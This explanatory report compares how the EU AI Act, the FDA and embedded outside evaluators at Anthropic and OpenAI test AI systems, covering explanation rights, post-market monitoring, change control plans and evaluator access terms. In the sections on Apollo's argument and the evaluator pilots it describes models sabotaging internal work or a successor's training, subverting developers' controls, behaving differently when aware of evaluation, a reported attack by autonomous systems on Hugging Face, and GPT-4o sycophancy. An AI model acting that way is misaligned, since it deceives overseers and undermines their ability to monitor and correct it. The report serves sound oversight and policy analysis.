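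Article 86 comes closest to a right to an explanation. When an organisation relies on certain high-risk systems for a decision that significantly affects someone, that person can ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. A bank might answer that a credit score counted most and that a short credit history had lowered it. If the bank got this answer from a second program that imitates the AI system, Rudin's objection to such explanations applies.

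Article 74 of the EU AI Act lets the national authorities that police products on sale see a system's documentation and its training and test data where they need them. They can demand source code only if they need it to assess compliance and if tests and audits based on the data and documents have proved insufficient. Where an outside assessor must approve a system before sale, a similar condition limits the assessor's access to the trained model and its parameters. The distinction between code and parameters matters because a neural network's source code reveals little about what the network has learned.

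The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers of the most powerful ones must evaluate them, including with tests that try to provoke bad behaviour. The Commission can also run its own evaluations and request access to the model's source code or to the model through an interface.

Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data after sale, following a written plan. How useful this is depends on what data the provider collects. A company that only logged complaints about a sepsis alarm would hear about false alerts but might never learn of patients the alarm had missed. To find those patients, it would have to compare the alerts with later diagnoses, as the Michigan researchers did.

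### What the FDA accepts as evidence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also judges AI medical devices mainly by their performance. Its 510(k) route compares a device with one already on sale, and its De Novo route covers new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, usually with clinical evidence. Makers of software that reads medical images typically compare its output with experts' judgements on images kept out of training. If the software is meant to assist doctors, the FDA may also ask for a study of how well doctors read images with and without it.

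IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the images, had stronger evidence than many devices. Michael Abràmoff and colleagues tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites before the FDA authorised it through the De Novo route in 2018. It detected 87.2% of patients with the disease, against a preset goal of 85%, and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it, against a goal of 82.5%. Only about 200 patients had the disease, so the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, and the true rate could have been below the goal. The study also measured agreement with expert graders and did not test whether patients kept more of their sight.

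US law does favour explainable software in one situation. Some software that advises doctors falls outside the FDA's definition of a device, so it needs no clearance. To qualify, it must, among other things, let doctors independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify. A pneumonia risk score with readable curves would be more likely to meet the review condition than a neural network, so developers have a practical reason to prefer readable models.

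### Approving changes before they happen

A device maker that significantly changes its model may need a new FDA clearance. Since 2022, US law has let makers submit a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA can approve together with the device. Under FDA guidance, the plan should include a description of the intended changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

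For example, the maker of an X-ray model might plan to retrain it every year on images from new scanners. Its protocol could require each version to detect at least 90% of pneumonia cases on every type of scanner, and to do no worse overall than the last version. A version that passes can go on sale without another submission. Similarly, under the EU Act, a system that keeps learning after sale doesn't need a new assessment for changes that the provider specified at the first one.

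These plans depend on the tests catching bad updates. If ten planned updates each make the model worse, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Reusing the same test images would add to the problem. A plan also covers only the changes the maker foresaw, but a hospital may buy a new scanner or start treating different patients without telling anyone.

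### How the 9.0% figure arose

Makers must tell the FDA when they learn that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, and the FDA can order further studies of some devices. But a doctor may not realise that software missed a tumour, so the error may go unreported. A prospective study, which follows patients from a chosen date onwards, can look for such errors systematically.

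*A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*, published by Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues in 2024, examined the FDA's public documents for 692 devices that reached the market between 1995 and 2023. Only 9.0% of the documents, covering about 62 devices, contained a prospective post-market study, a figure that Konrad and colleagues cite. Only 46.1% gave detailed results of performance studies, and 3.6% reported patients' race or ethnicity.

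The review covered only what companies reported in public documents. A company could have monitored its device without mentioning this in a document written for clearance, so the share of devices that went unmonitored may be lower than 91%. Still, a hospital reading the public documents would usually find no sign of a prospective study.

### Apollo's case against testing only the final model

The FDA can wait for a finished device because a device that nobody uses yet can hardly harm patients. This is less true of an AI model that its developer already uses internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders have usually tested models too late. They often received only the final checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights, shortly before public release.

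Apollo gives three reasons why this is insufficient. First, a model that its developers use internally could cause serious harm long before release, for instance by tampering with its successor's training. Apollo's main example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo says the problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final checkpoint could not have caught it.

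Second, the risk depends on the company's procedures as well as on the model. Suppose a company's monitors cover 60% of a model's internal use and detect 80% of the sabotage attempts there. They would catch a single attempt 48% of the time. If the model made five independent attempts, they would catch at least one about 96% of the time. A clean record is therefore good evidence against frequent sabotage but weak evidence against a single attempt. An outsider who tests the final model would not learn how much of its use the monitors covered.

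The third reason is evaluation awareness, which Apollo Research (2026) had already given in May as grounds for deeper access, including access to model internals. Records of internal use are also valuable here because the model produced them while doing actual work.

Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it does such assessments itself. But its first two reasons are strong, and they don't depend on interpretability. The final checkpoint still needs testing because the public will use that version. The case for examining internals is weaker, because such access has helped auditors in some experiments but not in others.

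### What the evaluators may see and publish

In September 2026, the companies committed to using outside evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, Anthropic said it could not publish all its safety information because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access comparable to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six-person team received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and is in early discussions with several other organisations.

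OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations. The terms differ considerably:

| Evaluator and company | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems and information, much as an employee would | Its conclusions; Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Two reports; OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
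| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, after OpenAI's redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, their written reasoning, selected alignment tests and safety case documents | A report on released models only, after OpenAI's redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals | Findings as the work progresses, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

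Goodfire is the only evaluator whose task is mainly to interpret a model's internals. The others will do a good deal of behavioural testing, with more models to test and far more information about how OpenAI trains and monitors them. Transluce can read a model's written reasoning, but that is also text the model produces, and it may not reflect the underlying computation.

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI. They will examine whether training rewards a model for subverting its developers' controls, whether tests can provoke such subversion, whether it happens in internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it. Under a restriction quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information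 or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project starting in early December. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff it sends. At least one of the models being assessed is for internal use only and may already be doing important work at the company. Transluce cannot publish results about that model, so outsiders will learn nothing about it from this project. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which gives the board some useful information.

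### Whether this is employee-like access

In September Sam Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to that. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and approves of the evaluators chosen, but he thinks that as a whole it falls short of the promise. He also thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work for OpenAI rather than an independent audit.

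In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements as standards develop.

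The GPT-4o update shows why access to a company's Slack matters. The test results were mostly good, but staff had reportedly set up a channel to discuss sycophancy, and an evaluator who could read it might have found the warning before the release.

### When access produces evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the promised access produce useful results. An evaluator who is allowed to look at records has evidence that a model is safe only after finding something in them that would have looked different if the model were unsafe. EconoTimes reported related remarks by Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, who stressed evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

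Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. It proposes that evaluators start from a developer's specific safety claims and try to verify or disprove them. For example, to check the claim that models have not attempted sabotage in internal use, an evaluator would examine the monitoring records and how much they cover.

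METR's first reports on Anthropic show both the value and the limits of access. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research. METR had seen a private version of the risk report and extensive other non-public data. Without that access, an outsider could not have used this evidence to question the company's judgement.

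However, the public has to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say which important evidence it had to leave out. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and even with full access, researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to weigh it.

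The earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had weaker formal protection. It disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. The reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report. Evaluators with deeper access see more of what a company wants to keep secret, so readers may be able to check less of their evidence.

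Giving readers reasons to trust the evaluator is one way to make the trade-off acceptable. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks for evaluators who keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company and accept no payment that depends on their findings. It also calls for several evaluating organisations at each company, all free to report where they disagree. Readers have better grounds to believe a conclusion that two teams reached independently from the same hidden records.

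### Who tests, and who can act on the result

Reviews under the EU AI Act and by the FDA cover a product for a stated use, while the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI examine how those companies build and run their models.

| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | FDA | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they test | A system's performance for its intended purpose | A device's performance for a stated medical use | Claims about models, training and monitoring |
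| Who tests | The provider, with an outside assessor in some cases | The maker, whose evidence the FDA reviews | An outside organisation that the developer admits |
| If the model changes | A substantial change requires a new assessment | A significant change needs a new submission, unless an approved plan covers it | A new assessment depends on the agreement |
| If new evidence shows a danger | Authorities can order a fix or withdrawal | The FDA can seek or order a recall | The evaluator can report it, and the developer decides what to do |

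Regulators have legal powers that embedded evaluators lack, but they usually learn of a problem from the developer or after someone has reported harm. Embedded evaluators may see a problem earlier, but they need the developer's permission to be there. A law could require developers to give evaluators access and give a regulator the power to act on what the evaluators find.

Timing limits both approaches. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the policy institute GovAI, recommends that assessments run continuously and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter. OpenAI's first project with Transluce lasts six weeks, and its first with Apollo lasts four months. A quarterly report would have come too late for the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released and began to withdraw within five days. To help, an evaluator would have had to see the update, and the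 staff's doubts about it, before the release.
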